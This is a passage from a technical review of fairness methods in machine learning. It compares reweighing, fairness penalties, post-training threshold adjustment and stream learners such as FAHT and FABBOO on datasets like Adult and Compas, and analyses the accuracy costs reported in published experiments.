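Reweighing, a method of Kamiran and Calders, gives some training cases more weight than others, so that group and outcome become independent in the data:

weight = number of such cases expected under independence ÷ actual number

In the first section's example, five men and five women applied for a job and six people succeeded, so independence would mean that three men and three women succeeded.

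| | Actual number | Expected number | Weight of each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who got the job | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Men who didn't | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Women who got the job | 2 | 3 | 1.50 |
| Women who didn't | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

A mistake about a successful woman now counts twice as much as a mistake about a successful man. In the weighted data, both groups have a success rate of 60%. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) reports that reweighing removed the whole gap from three benchmark datasets without changing any labels. The trained model can still have a gap because features such as occupation carry information about a person's sex.

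Other methods rewrite the records. One of them, Learning Fair Representations, replaces each record with a version that reveals less about the group. In the same tests, it often left Adult and Compas, the dataset of Florida defendants, with no positive labels, and it made every label positive in German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 bank customers. Giving every record the same label reduced the gap to zero but made the data useless for training.

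### Adding a penalty to training

A neural network learns by repeatedly adjusting its internal weights to reduce a quantity called the loss. The simplest parity penalty, one of five that Liu, Chen and colleagues compare in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), adds a second term to the loss:

loss = prediction error + λ × |average score of group 1 − average score of group 2|

The network scores a small batch of cases, and the program computes both terms and changes the weights slightly to lower their sum. If the men in a batch have an average score of 0.30 and the women 0.12, the penalty is 0.18λ. Reducing the penalty moves the men's scores down and the women's up, while reducing the prediction error moves each score towards the recorded outcome. After many batches, the scores settle at a compromise between the two. The developer can't tell in advance what gap a given λ will produce.

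Equal average scores don't guarantee equal selection rates, as the section on accumulation explained. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a penalty that compares the groups' whole score distributions, p and q:

−log [ (∫pq)² / (∫p² × ∫q²) ]

The fraction is 1 if the distributions are identical, which makes the penalty zero, and it approaches 0 as they stop overlapping.

A developer can also set a limit on the gap instead of choosing a penalty for it. The exponentiated gradient method treats this as a game in which one player chooses a classifier with few errors and the other raises the penalty for exceeding the limit, until neither can do much better.

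### Adjusting the decisions afterwards

The previous section derived the most accurate thresholds under parity. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, set out how a program finds them with the method of Zeng and colleagues:

1. Train a model that estimates each person's chance of a positive outcome, separately for each group.
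2. Approve everyone whose chance is above one half, and measure the parity gap.
3. If the gap is within the tolerance, keep these decisions.
4. Otherwise, move the two groups' thresholds apart, using the formulas in the previous section, until the gap is just within the tolerance.

The gap shrinks steadily as the thresholds move apart, so the program can find the right pair by halving the search range at each check. With 50,000 people it needs about 16 checks, which is far less work than retraining the model. A company can therefore tighten or loosen its tolerance long after training.

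Steps 2 to 4 use scores and groups but no outcomes, so *Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) sets aside a fifth of the Adult data, without labels, for the adjustment. Without the noise added for privacy, the amount by which the gap may exceed its target shrinks with the square root of the number of people in this set, so quadrupling that number halves it. Like any method with separate thresholds, the method uses each person's group to decide, which the law may prohibit.

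### The newest results

The table covers three experiments from 2025, all using small neural networks as the base learner. Liu and colleagues trained the same network with and without each penalty on Adult, Compas and ACSIncome, the replacement for Adult that Ding and colleagues built from newer census surveys. The rows show results for the simple penalty on average scores.

In *FairContrast*, Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues (2025) trained a network to give the two people in each selected pair similar representations. The method pairs each high-income man with a high-income woman, and everyone else with someone of the same sex and income class. Besides Adult, they used German Credit and Heritage Health, a dataset of about 50,000 patients.

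*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) includes a published method that adjusts decisions after training, with a tolerance of 5 points.

| Experiment | Dataset and groups | Parity gap, points | Accuracy, % | Accuracy cost, points | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, penalty | Adult, sex | 16.52 → 1.29 | 85.63 → 82.42 | 3.21 | 10 |
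| Same | Adult, race | 13.47 → 2.45 | 84.42 → 83.64 | 0.78 | 10 |
| Same | Compas, sex | 13.22 → 5.78 | 66.85 → 64.20 | 2.65 | 10 |
| Same | Compas, race | 17.24 → 8.70 | 66.99 → 64.98 | 2.01 | 10 |
| Same | ACSIncome, sex | 10.26 → 0.96 | 82.04 → 81.32 | 0.72 | 10 |
| Same | ACSIncome, race | 10.06 → 0.56 | 81.23 → 81.25 | −0.02 | 10 |
| Tayebi and colleagues, pairing | Adult, sex | 18.55 → 2.55 | 84.5 → 84.4 | 0.1 | 5 |
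| Same | German Credit, age | 31.25 → 0.99 | 78.5 → 78.0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Same | Heritage Health, age | 64.68 → 41.35 | 84.64 → 84.3 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Jiang and Dobriban, adjustment | Compas, two groups | 28 → 6 | 68 → 67 | 1 | 50 |
| Same | ACSIncome, five groups | 25 → 6 | 79 → 78 | 1 | 50 |

Liu and colleagues report relative changes, so their "3.75%" for Adult by sex corresponds to the 3.21 points in the table. Jiang and Dobriban round accuracy to whole points, so a reported loss of 1 point could be anywhere from just above zero to almost 2. The small loss on Heritage Health is easier to understand given that a gap of 41 points remained.

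The choice of method matters as much as the choice of dataset. On Adult by sex, the five penalties reduced accuracy by between 2.32 and 3.82 points, and the penalty on whole distributions reduced it least. An older method that Tayebi and colleagues tested on Adult reduced accuracy by 3.2 points and still left a gap of 13.5.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports a larger loss of accuracy. Its experiment on Adult shifted the groups' prevalence in the training data and then forced the model's internal representation to be independent of the group. The gap fell from 24 points to 1, and accuracy fell from 84% to 78%.

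Closing the parity gap can widen or narrow other gaps. On Adult by sex, the simple penalty increased the gap in equal opportunity from 8 points to about 20. In Jiang and Dobriban's experiments, adjusting for parity reduced that gap from 27 points to 4 on Compas and from 24 to 7 on ACSIncome. But on ACSIncome it increased the differences in how often a positive prediction was correct from 23 points to 35. When they required groups to be roughly equal on parity, equalized odds and the correctness of positive predictions together, accuracy fell by 7 points on Compas and 10 on ACSIncome. Even an adjustment that used the test outcomes lost 6 and 10 points, so most of the loss comes from combining the conditions rather than from a poor method.

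### The first half of the gap and the last few points

Closing the first half of a gap lowers accuracy much less than closing the second half. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* also tested a milder version of its method, which hides the group only among people with the same outcome. This version closed 13 of the 24 points and lowered accuracy by 2 points. The full version closed another 10 points and lowered accuracy by 4 more.

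On Adult, with groups defined by sex, narrowing an already small gap lowered accuracy more per point than narrowing a large one. The penalty on whole distributions reduced the gap by 14.1 points and accuracy by 2.32 points, or 0.16 per point of gap. Another penalty brought the gap down to 0.71, which is 1.7 points smaller, but its accuracy was a further 1.50 points lower, or 0.88 per point. The comparison is rough because it involves two different penalties, and accuracy might fall less steeply with a single method.

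The best thresholds change borderline decisions first, and they reverse decisions made with fairly high confidence only when the tolerance is strict. Sakata and Fukuchi prove that this also holds after a network has transformed the data.

After training networks with different values of λ, researchers usually keep those that no other network beats on both accuracy and parity. These networks make up the Pareto front. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, point out that a weighted penalty can miss part of it. Suppose three networks have error rates of 20%, 19% and 15%, and parity gaps of 0, 10 and 20 points. The second has a lower total loss than the first only if λ is below 0.1, and a lower total loss than the third only if λ is above 0.4, so no value of λ selects it. Yet it is the most accurate of the three that a regulator who allows a gap of up to 10 points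 would accept.

The best possible curve has no such dents, as the previous section explained, but the curve through the networks an experiment produces may have them. Wei and Niethammer scale error and unfairness to run from 0 to 1, weight them, and minimise the larger of the two weighted values. With equal weights, this selects the middle network.

### Which method is best?

Large comparisons of methods go back at least to 2019, when Friedler and colleagues found that results were sensitive to how they split the data into training and test sets. The Fair Fairness Benchmark of 2023 tested methods that act during training under one procedure, because inconsistent settings had made results hard to compare across papers.

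In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Cruz and Hardt found that, on a variety of datasets, a simple adjustment after training did at least as well as every other method they evaluated. This is a strong argument for trying the simplest method first. But they equalised error rates, not selection rates, so their result doesn't establish that the same holds for statistical parity.

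The newer evidence on parity is mixed. Sakata and Fukuchi scored each method by the area its trade-off curve covers, where a larger area is better. On Adult, adjusted thresholds scored 0.79, ahead of two methods that act during training, which scored 0.72 and 0.76. On Compas, the thresholds scored 0.76, behind the other two at 0.82 and 0.84. The Compas scores varied between the five runs by a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.08, so even this difference may be due to chance. Sakata and Fukuchi's own method trains the network so that more borderline cases lie close to the thresholds needed for parity, which reduces the accuracy lost in a later adjustment. It scored 0.80 on Adult and 0.82 on Compas.

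Angelozzi and Arcolezi compared eight methods on four datasets with 20 random seeds. Methods that adjust decisions tended to offer the best trade-offs. Reweighing reliably reduced the parity gap but measurably lowered accuracy, while the two methods that act during training kept accuracy high but reduced the gap less. They were mainly interested in models trained on artificial records with noise added to protect privacy, so the ranking may not hold for ordinary data.

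Adjusting the thresholds is a sensible starting point for a developer who is allowed to use group membership, since it takes little effort and is easy to reverse. Where the law forbids using group membership, the choice is between reweighing and a penalty, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour either.

### The cost in profit

The amount of money a lender loses by imposing parity depends on which mistakes parity adds. Suppose parity lowers accuracy by one percentage point among 1,000 applicants, which means ten extra mistakes, and a default again loses four times what a repaid loan earns. The lender loses the earnings of ten loans if it makes all ten mistakes by refusing applicants who would have repaid, and the earnings of forty if it makes them by approving applicants who default.

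In *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021), Kozodoi and colleagues compared fairness methods on seven real credit datasets, measuring profit as well as the usual indicators of prediction quality. They also checked each method against several fairness criteria, not only the one it was designed to satisfy. They concluded that lenders can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at a relatively low cost, but they recommended equal error rates instead of statistical parity as a measure of fairness for credit scores.

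Parity may require lending to people whom the old rules refused, and credit records contain little evidence of how they would have behaved. This weakens such profit estimates but doesn't affect accuracy measured on census data.

### Why published costs disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the data. *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan, 2026) lists the gaps between men and women in the labels of five datasets, from 19.5 points in Adult to 7.5 in German Credit. A model that starts with a small gap needs less correction. The gap also depends on which attribute is compared. On German Credit, the network of Tayebi and colleagues had a gap of 31 points between age groups before any correction. Work by Ding and colleagues in 2021 implies that the loss of accuracy on Adult is also specific to its income threshold of $50,000.

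A weak base learner can make it look as if parity doesn't reduce accuracy. One of the penalties in Liu and colleagues' comparison reduced the parity gap by race on Adult from 13.5 to 7.9 points and raised accuracy by 0.56 points. A constraint can't raise the best achievable accuracy, so the unconstrained network must have fallen short of it. That network's accuracy also differed by 1.2 points between the sex and race experiments, although both used the same dataset. This difference is larger than the total loss of accuracy from the simple penalty in the race experiment.

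The same caution applies to the 0.1 points in *FairContrast*. The results of Zeng and colleagues on Adult suggest that reducing the gap from 18.55 to 2.55 should lower accuracy by roughly one point, if the slope of the curve changes evenly. The pairing method may be better, but it also adds a second training objective, which could improve the network in ways unrelated to parity.

Because the curve is steep near zero, small differences in the tolerated gap have large effects on accuracy. An experiment that stops at a gap of 5 or 6 points, like Jiang and Dobriban's, leaves out the range where accuracy falls fastest. The decision threshold also has a large effect. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* reports an accuracy loss of 6 points on Adult with a threshold of 0.5. With lower thresholds, chosen to balance the two kinds of error, the same methods lost 9 points and reduced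 the gap from 40 points to 4.

Access to group membership could matter more than any of this. In the previous section's lender example, banning its use made parity more than four times as costly. Papers that compare methods that use group membership with methods that don't are therefore comparing legal situations as well as algorithms.

Some accuracy losses look small because of how researchers choose which runs to report. Ekanayake and colleagues tried 50 settings of their method and averaged the five most accurate runs among those that met, or came closest to meeting, limits on the parity gap and privacy. Suppose all 50 settings were equally good and met the limits, and their measured accuracy varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best five would then average about 1.7 points above the true accuracy, enough to hide many of the losses in the table. Liu and colleagues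 avoided this problem by tuning their penalties within the training data. Tayebi and colleagues report average accuracy but the largest parity gap in five runs, which makes their method look less fair than the average gap would.

The results also depend on how the data is randomly split. On Compas by race, the accuracy of the network with the simple penalty had a standard deviation of 3.7 points over ten splits. If the runs with and without the penalty are treated as independent, a 95% interval for the 2.0-point drop in accuracy runs from about −0.7 to 4.7 points. Compas has only about 6,000 people, and single results on it are not very reliable. On Adult by sex, the standard deviations were below 0.4 points, so the 3.2-point drop there is clearly not due to chance.

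### Accuracy against the recorded labels

All these experiments treat the recorded labels as correct. Errors in the labels don't change the parity gap of a given set of decisions, but they affect the measured accuracy and can make an improvement in accuracy look like a loss.

In the earlier case, bank staff recorded late payments as defaults only in group 2. A model that approved exactly the people who would repay would differ from the records on 80 of the 1,000 applicants. A model that copied the records would score 100%, so an experiment would measure an accuracy of 92% and an accuracy cost of 8 points for the first model, even though it made no mistakes about who would repay.

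The label in Adult is a person's income in a survey, and the data include no loan or job applications. A 3-point loss of accuracy means that a model predicts incomes from 1994 slightly less well. A bank can't use that figure to estimate how many loans would fail, and an employer can't use it to estimate how many good applicants it would miss.

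## Experiments on data streams

On a data stream, a learner has to keep the parity gap small while its model keeps changing. Most experiments use the test-then-train procedure described earlier. On Adult, most of the methods in this section are between 0.4 points more accurate and 2.7 points less accurate than their own base learners, which is similar to the results on fixed datasets. One method that also corrects for class imbalance loses about five points. Some methods close less than a third of the gap. On data with few positive cases, a small gap may only mean that the model rarely predicts a positive.

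### Swapping labels chunk by chunk

One approach is to correct the training data before the model learns from it. Iosifidis, Tran and Ntoutsi (2019), in *Fairness-enhancing interventions in stream classification*, cut the stream into chunks of 1,000 cases. If the model's gap in a chunk is too large, the program swaps some labels and trains the model on the altered chunk. It gives M women with negative labels a positive one and M men with positive labels a negative one. With N₁ men and N₂ women in the chunk, of whom A₁ and A₂ are positive,

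M = (A₁ × N₂ − A₂ × N₁) / (N₁ + N₂)

Suppose a chunk has 670 men, 201 of them with high incomes, and 330 women, 36 of them with high incomes. The formula gives 42 swaps of each kind, so 42 men lose a positive label and 42 women gain one. This leaves 159 men and 78 women with positive labels, about 24% of each group, and keeps the total at 237. A naive Bayes model ranks everyone by their chance of a positive label. The program then picks the highest-ranked women among those with negative labels and the lowest-ranked men among those with positive labels. These people are close to the border between the classes, so changing their labels should distort the model least.

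The results depend heavily on the base learner. The best results on Adult came from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each person the majority label among the ten most similar people in the previous chunk. Its gap fell from 19 points to 4, and its accuracy fell by almost 1%. This classifier copies labels directly, which may be why altering them works so well. With naive Bayes, the method failed to remove the gap.

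Label swapping did less well in later tests. When Zhang and Zhao ran it on Adult, it left a gap of 23.1 points with an accuracy of 74.3%, while an ordinary tree had a gap of 24.1 points and an accuracy of 82.2%. Iosifidis and colleagues compared methods on nine datasets in 2021, and on every one label swapping left a larger cumulative gap than a boosting method with no correction. They attribute this to label swapping's restriction to single chunks. That could explain why old gaps persist, but not why the gap is larger than without any correction.

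### Trees that reward smaller gaps

A decision tree sorts people by one feature at a time and predicts the majority class in the branch where a person ends up. A Hoeffding tree can grow on a stream without storing past cases, because each branch end keeps only counts. It splits a branch once the best feature's score leads the runner-up's by more than

√( R² × ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of cases seen there, R the range of the score and δ the accepted risk of choosing the wrong feature. With R = 1 and a risk of one in ten million, the lead must be 0.09 after 1,000 cases but only 0.03 after 10,000. The usual score is information gain, the amount by which a split reduces uncertainty about the class.

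Zhang and Ntoutsi (2019), in *FAHT*, changed this score to include parity. Their Fairness-Aware Hoeffding Tree uses

score = information gain × fairness gain

fairness gain = size of the gap before the split − average size of the gap in the new branches

where larger branches count for more in the average. If one feature has an information gain of 0.10 and a fairness gain of 0.02, and another has 0.06 and 0.05, the tree splits on the second because 0.003 is more than 0.002. On Adult, the ordinary tree split on capital gains first and FAHT on age. Zhang and Ntoutsi consider age the fairer choice because income rises with age for both sexes. However, in their own table age is slightly more strongly correlated with sex (−0.09) than capital gains are (−0.05).

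The formula has two weaknesses. If the fairness gain is zero, FAHT uses the information gain alone instead of multiplying it by a small fraction, so a split that leaves the gap unchanged can beat one that reduces it. The more serious weakness is that the formula measures gaps in the recorded labels within each branch, not in the tree's decisions. In the earlier example of a university with two departments, splitting by department reduces the gap in the labels from 24 points to zero in both branches, which is the best possible fairness gain. But the tree would then admit everyone who applied to engineering and nobody who applied to history, which means 80% of the men and 20% of the women, a gap of 60 points.

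Zhang and Zhao's successor, 2CFAHT, is designed for concept drift. When a branch starts to perform worse, the program grows an alternative beside it and switches to the alternative if it does better. The score is

score = information gain × e^(γ × fairness gain)

with a fairness gain that counts small branches as much as large ones. A split that leaves the gap unchanged now has a factor of exactly 1, and one that reduces it has a factor above 1, so the problem at zero disappears. The weight γ follows the drift. If accuracy drops by 10% and the gap doesn't get worse, γ falls by 10%, and if only the gap gets worse, γ rises.

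The table compares FAHT with a baseline Hoeffding tree, and 2CFAHT with a baseline adaptive Hoeffding tree, which also replaces outdated branches but ignores parity. Zhang and Ntoutsi shuffled the data, while Zhang and Zhao sorted them by race to simulate drift.

| Comparison | Dataset and order | Accuracy, % | Parity gap, points | Accuracy cost, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree → FAHT | Adult, shuffled | 83.91 → 81.83 | 22.59 → 16.29 | 2.08 |
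| Same | Adult, sorted | 82.16 → 81.62 | 24.14 → 17.20 | 0.54 |
| Same | KDD Census, shuffled | 95.06 → 94.28 | 6.84 → 3.20 | 0.78 |
| Same | KDD Census, sorted | 93.11 → 93.06 | 6.61 → 3.63 | 0.05 |
| Adaptive tree → 2CFAHT | Adult, sorted | 84.62 → 85.01 | 23.20 → 11.15 | −0.39 |
| Same | KDD Census, sorted | 94.06 → 95.03 | 7.24 → 0.88 | −0.97 |

Merely changing the order of the cases made FAHT's accuracy cost on Adult almost four times as large. (Zhang and Ntoutsi print a relative loss of 8.20% for KDD Census, but their accuracies imply 0.82%.)

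2CFAHT is 2.85 points more accurate on Adult than the plain Hoeffding tree, but the adaptive Hoeffding tree, which ignores parity, already gains 2.46 of those points. Zhang and Zhao also tested the drift handling with FAHT's old score. That version had an accuracy of 83.76%, which is 0.86 points below the adaptive tree, and a gap of 19.14 points. Switching to the new score improved both figures. This is possible because choosing the split that looks best at each step rarely produces the most accurate tree. But the comparison uses only one ordering of each dataset, and another might have given a different result.

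### When refusing everyone would score better

On KDD Census, a model that predicts a low income for everyone is 93.8% accurate and has no gap. On the sorted data, this useless rule is more accurate than FAHT and has a smaller gap. It also beats the plain Hoeffding tree. A model can be less accurate than this rule only if more than half of its positive predictions are wrong, because each correct positive prediction adds one right answer relative to the rule and each wrong one removes one.

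Class imbalance causes this problem. When positives are rare, finding them adds little to accuracy. A learner trained for accuracy therefore selects few people from either group, which keeps its parity gap small. A method that makes the model select even fewer people then appears to make it fairer.

In Zhang and Zhao's counts for KDD Census, the Hoeffding tree predicted a high income for 1,782 women, and FAHT for only 1,383. Together with the reported gaps, these counts imply that the number of men predicted a high income fell from about 11,100 to 6,500. FAHT therefore narrowed the gap by levelling down. A statistical test on the counts for women establishes only that the two trees treat women differently, though Zhang and Zhao say it shows a benefit for women. Under FAHT, 961 women lost a favourable prediction and 562 gained one. On Adult, by contrast, the number of women predicted a high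 income rose from 814 to 1,030.

Wang and colleagues propose a test that exposes such results. They replace 10% of the unconstrained model's predictions with a single label, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. The gap shrinks as the share grows, and a serious method should be more accurate than this crude one at the same gap. FAHT fails the test on KDD Census. In the shuffled run, refusing a random 53% of the people the Hoeffding tree approved would leave the same gap as FAHT, 3.20 points, with an accuracy of about 94.4%, slightly above FAHT's 94.28%. FAHT passes the test on Adult.

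In experiments on four datasets, Wang and colleagues found that FAHT beat the crude method in 32% of cases. FABBOO, the boosting method that Iosifidis and colleagues designed around cumulative parity, beat it in 58%. Wang and colleagues' own method, which adds artificial examples to balance the data, beat it in 79%, though they also devised the test.

The most extreme cases are in the nine-dataset comparison by Iosifidis and colleagues. On New York police data, where the task is to predict felonies, FAHT had a gap of less than 0.1 points but found only 0.37% of the felonies. A version of FABBOO that corrects each chunk separately had an equally small gap because it predicted a felony for almost everyone. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 50%.

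### Lowering the protected group's threshold

FABBOO deals with class imbalance and parity separately. It trains 20 adaptive Hoeffding trees in sequence and gives more weight to the rarer class. If 24% of recent cases are positive and 76% are negative, the imbalance is 0.24 − 0.76 = −0.52. FABBOO then divides the weight of a positive case by 1 − 0.52, which roughly doubles it, and the weight of a negative case by 1 + 0.52, which reduces it by about a third.

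To enforce parity, the program changes the threshold for the protected group as follows:

1. It computes the cumulative gap and compares it with a tolerance, which was 0.01 points in the experiments.
2. If the gap is larger, it computes the number of approvals owed to the protected group, using the formula in the section on accumulation.
3. It looks at the latest members of the protected group whose true label was positive, up to 2,000 of them, and ranks those it wrongly refused by their scores.
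4. If it owes 40 approvals, the 40th highest score on this list becomes the group's new threshold.

If that score is 0.38, a woman now needs 0.38 for a favourable prediction, while a man still needs 0.5. The program picks the threshold from people whose true outcome was positive, so it needs outcome data, although measuring the parity gap doesn't.

Iosifidis and colleagues tried lists of 500 to 10,000 past cases on artificial streams with drift. Long lists gave slightly better predictions but larger gaps, because they still contained scores from before the drift.

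### A cost whose sign depends on the metric

Comparing two simpler learners from the same experiments isolates the effect of the threshold. OSBoost is the underlying boosting method, without correction for parity or class imbalance. OFIB adds the parity adjustment but not the class weights. The table shows the change from OSBoost to OFIB on eight of the nine datasets.

| Dataset | Parity gap, points | Balanced accuracy, % | Kappa × 100 |
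|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 17.83 → 0.19 | 73.91 → 74.13 | 52.91 → 48.17 |
| Bank marketing | 3.22 → 0.37 | 64.54 → 67.94 | 36.45 → 41.14 |
| Compas | 27.30 → 1.95 | 65.20 → 64.34 | 30.57 → 28.67 |
| Credit default | 1.95 → 0.27 | 63.34 → 64.00 | 32.92 → 31.85 |
| KDD Census | 3.77 → 0.07 | 64.77 → 66.64 | 39.47 → 37.56 |
| Law school | 1.61 → 0.50 | 57.19 → 58.33 | 21.06 → 23.44 |
| New York police | 0.75 → 0.03 | 52.24 → 52.23 | 6.45 → 6.75 |
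| Artificial data | 7.98 → −0.65 | 63.43 → 63.76 | 32.83 → 31.78 |

Kappa measures how much better a classifier does than chance:

kappa = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

Chance accuracy is the accuracy a random guesser would get if it made the same share of positive predictions as the classifier. For OSBoost on Adult, accuracy is about 84% and chance accuracy about 66%, so kappa is 0.18 ÷ 0.34, or 0.53.

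Parity appears to leave balanced accuracy unchanged or improve it on most of these datasets, but it lowers kappa on five of the eight. On Adult, the rise in balanced accuracy is small enough to be due to chance, but the fall in kappa is not. The reason can be worked out from the reported figures. OSBoost found 53.7% of the high earners and classified 94.2% of the low earners correctly. OFIB approved more women, which raised the first figure to 59.7% and lowered the second to 88.6%. Balanced accuracy gives the two changes equal weight, so they nearly cancel out. But Adult has three times as many low earners as high earners, so plain accuracy fell from about 84.1% to 81.4%. This drop of 2.7 points is close to the 3.2 points lost with the simple penalty on the fixed version of Adult.

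The rise in balanced accuracy doesn't support parity either. OSBoost predicts too few positives to maximize balanced accuracy, so lowering the threshold for everyone might have raised it just as well.

FABBOO is OFIB with the class weights added. On Adult, adding them raised balanced accuracy by another 2.1 points, to 76.3%, and lowered plain accuracy by another 2.3 points, to about 79.1%. The gap in plain accuracy between FABBOO and an ordinary learner therefore combines the accuracy lost to parity with the accuracy lost to finding more of the rare class.

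Amarasinghe, Pham and colleagues (2024) report such a comparison on six datasets in *Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimisation for Fairness-Aware Self Adjusting Memory Classifiers in Data Streams*. On their credit data, a plain Hoeffding tree had an accuracy of 79.4% and a gap of 1.6 points, while FABBOO had an accuracy of 73.2% and almost no gap. Parity can't account for this loss of 6.2 points. Closing a gap requires an accuracy loss of at most the smaller group's share times the gap (see the section on theorems). That share can't exceed one half, so parity accounts for at most half the gap, or 0.8 points. On KDD Census, FABBOO was 6.4 points less accurate than the tree, and half the tree's gap is only 0.9 points. Most of the difference must come from the class weights and other features of the learner.

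### Cumulative correction against chunks

Averaged over the nine datasets, the version of FABBOO that corrects each chunk of 1,000 cases separately had a balanced accuracy of 62.0%, against 71.1% for the cumulative version, and a cumulative gap of 5.2 points, against 0.7. On Adult, it correctly classified 98.7% of the high earners, but its balanced accuracy was only 61.6%, so it must have misclassified about three quarters of the low earners. Its gap on Adult was still 17 points, about the same as with no correction.

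Iosifidis and colleagues attribute this to late adjustment of the threshold, which swung widely on the streams they plotted. This is good evidence against their chunk-based design but weaker evidence against the goal of parity in recent decisions, because they don't report the gaps within chunks, and a sliding window might have reacted sooner.

The chunk version had higher balanced accuracy than the cumulative version only on the Loan dataset, at 68.2% against 66.9%. Its gap there was 6.4 points in favour of women, while the cumulative version had a gap of 3.2 points in favour of men.

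### Parity against other kinds of fairness

In 2025, Lammers and colleagues compared two versions of FABBOO, one that enforces parity and one that enforces equal opportunity. They also tested FAHT and their own method, Continuous Fair SMOTE (CFSMOTE). CFSMOTE adds artificial cases that resemble real ones to the smaller of four groups (men and women with positive and negative labels). Before the model learns from any case, the program switches the person's sex and discards the case if the prediction changes.

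The experiments measure individual fairness in a similar way, as the difference in the chance of a correct prediction when a person's recorded sex is switched and all other features stay the same. For a single yes-or-no prediction, this difference is either 0 or 100%, so the average over people is the share whose prediction depends on their recorded sex.

| Dataset | Learner | Balanced accuracy, % | Parity gap, points | Equal-opportunity gap, points | Individual measure, % |
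|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | FABBOO, parity | 76.81 | 0.19 | 18.41 | 30.34 |
| Adult | FABBOO, equal opportunity | 78.75 | 18.32 | 1.78 | 8.50 |
| Adult | CFSMOTE | 79.23 | 20.81 | 2.30 | 3.28 |
| Adult | FAHT | 70.61 | 17.23 | 21.97 | 1.27 |
| KDD Census | FABBOO, parity | 80.27 | 0.06 | 8.77 | 11.27 |
| KDD Census | FABBOO, equal opportunity | 80.67 | 5.80 | 1.83 | 4.27 |
| KDD Census | CFSMOTE | 83.01 | 9.06 | 4.77 | 1.70 |
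| KDD Census | FAHT | 59.46 | 2.36 | 8.44 | 0.17 |

FABBOO's balanced accuracy was 1.9 points lower on Adult when it enforced statistical parity instead of equal opportunity, and 0.4 points lower on KDD Census, where there was a smaller gap to close. These differences don't measure the full loss of accuracy from enforcing parity, because the equal-opportunity version is also constrained.

The effects on the other measures are much larger. On Adult, the parity version closed an 18-point gap in selection rates but opened another 18-point gap among people who really had high incomes. This is expected, since Bargh and colleagues showed that parity and equal error rates conflict for an accurate classifier when base rates differ. FABBOO lowers the threshold for women until it selects women and men at the same rate, so it presumably finds a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning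 men.

The 30% on the individual measure also results directly from the separate thresholds. Anyone whose score falls between the two thresholds would get a different prediction if the record showed the other sex.

But a good score on the individual measure doesn't mean that the groups receive positive predictions at similar rates. FAHT has the lowest values in the table, probably because its trees rarely split on sex, but it still has a parity gap of 17 points on Adult. The measure doesn't capture the effect of features correlated with sex, such as working hours, because they stay the same when the program switches a person's sex.

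CFSMOTE is meant to balance the classes without widening the gap, not to produce parity. An older method, C-SMOTE, does widen the gap. On Adult, with a single tree as the base learner, the gap was 30.8 points with C-SMOTE and 20.2 with CFSMOTE, compared with 19.5 in the labels. Balanced accuracy was 2.3 points lower with CFSMOTE than with C-SMOTE.

### Newer designs

Zhang and colleagues built FARF, a forest of many trees that trains less on men with high incomes instead of adding cases for women. Each tree normally trains on every case about six times. For men with high incomes, FARF multiplies this number by the cumulative gap whenever the gap is positive, so at a gap of 0.20 each tree trains on each such man 1.2 times on average. At a gap of 0.01, the average falls to 0.06, and at zero it jumps back to six, so the correction is, oddly, strongest just before the model reaches parity. Users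 can avoid this jump by setting a fixed multiplier.

Amarasinghe and colleagues weight each feature in a nearest-neighbour classifier. When the parity gap has been rising over several windows of 1,000 cases, they run an evolutionary search for weights that improve both accuracy and parity. On Adult, accuracy went from 78.4% to 78.7% and the gap from 13.1 points to 12.0, averaged over 30 runs. On a Dutch census dataset, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 79.4% and the gap fell from 39.6 points to 26.9. The method does not seem to reduce accuracy, but it leaves most of the gap in place.

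Most of these experiments use tables of personal data. *Enhancing Group Fairness in Online Settings Using Oblique Decision Forests* (2023) also tests its trees on images and text, and it measures parity over all predictions made during the stream.

### How realistic are the streams?

Adult and KDD Census are static survey datasets. Shuffling them produces a stream without drift, which doesn't test how a learner copes with the changes that motivated these methods. Sorting them by race produces an artificial change, since no bank receives all its applications from one ethnic group before the next. Lammers and colleagues used static datasets because they found no suitable real streams with both class imbalance and a large enough gap, and they call for better benchmarks.

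Six of the nine datasets that Iosifidis and colleagues used are static, and one of the other three is artificial. The test-then-train procedure also reveals everyone's true outcome immediately. A real lender doesn't learn which of its refusals were mistakes, so it would have trouble running step 3 of FABBOO's adjustment.

The remaining two datasets have a real order in time, but only Loan also has a benefit, a repaid loan, as its positive class. Loan is the closest of the nine datasets to a lender's situation, and FABBOO had its largest remaining gap there. The gap fell from 5.6 points with OSBoost to 3.2 with FABBOO, while balanced accuracy fell from 68.7% to 66.9%.

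In several of the other tasks, the "positive" class is an undesirable outcome: reoffending in Compas, a missed payment in the credit default data and a felony in the New York police data. The parity gap is still a valid measure of difference here, but the correction can harm the people it is meant to protect. OSBoost predicted default about 2 points more often for men than for women. The method treats this as a disadvantage for women and lowers their threshold, so it predicts more defaults among them. A bank that followed these predictions would refuse more women than before.

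## Simulations in which the true outcomes are known

If the recorded labels understate how many people in the protected group have a positive outcome, part of the measured loss of accuracy comes from disagreeing with wrong labels. Researchers can't tell from ordinary data how large this part is. Some therefore start from data with known outcomes, add a bias of their own, train a model on the biased data and test it against both the biased labels and the true outcomes. Enforcing parity raises accuracy on the true outcomes in some of these simulations and lowers it in others, depending mainly on the kind of bias and on whether the groups' true outcomes differ.

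### A fifth of the good borrowers misrecorded

Label bias occurs when the process that produces the labels treats the groups differently. For example, a hiring manager may give lower ratings to equally good candidates from one group.

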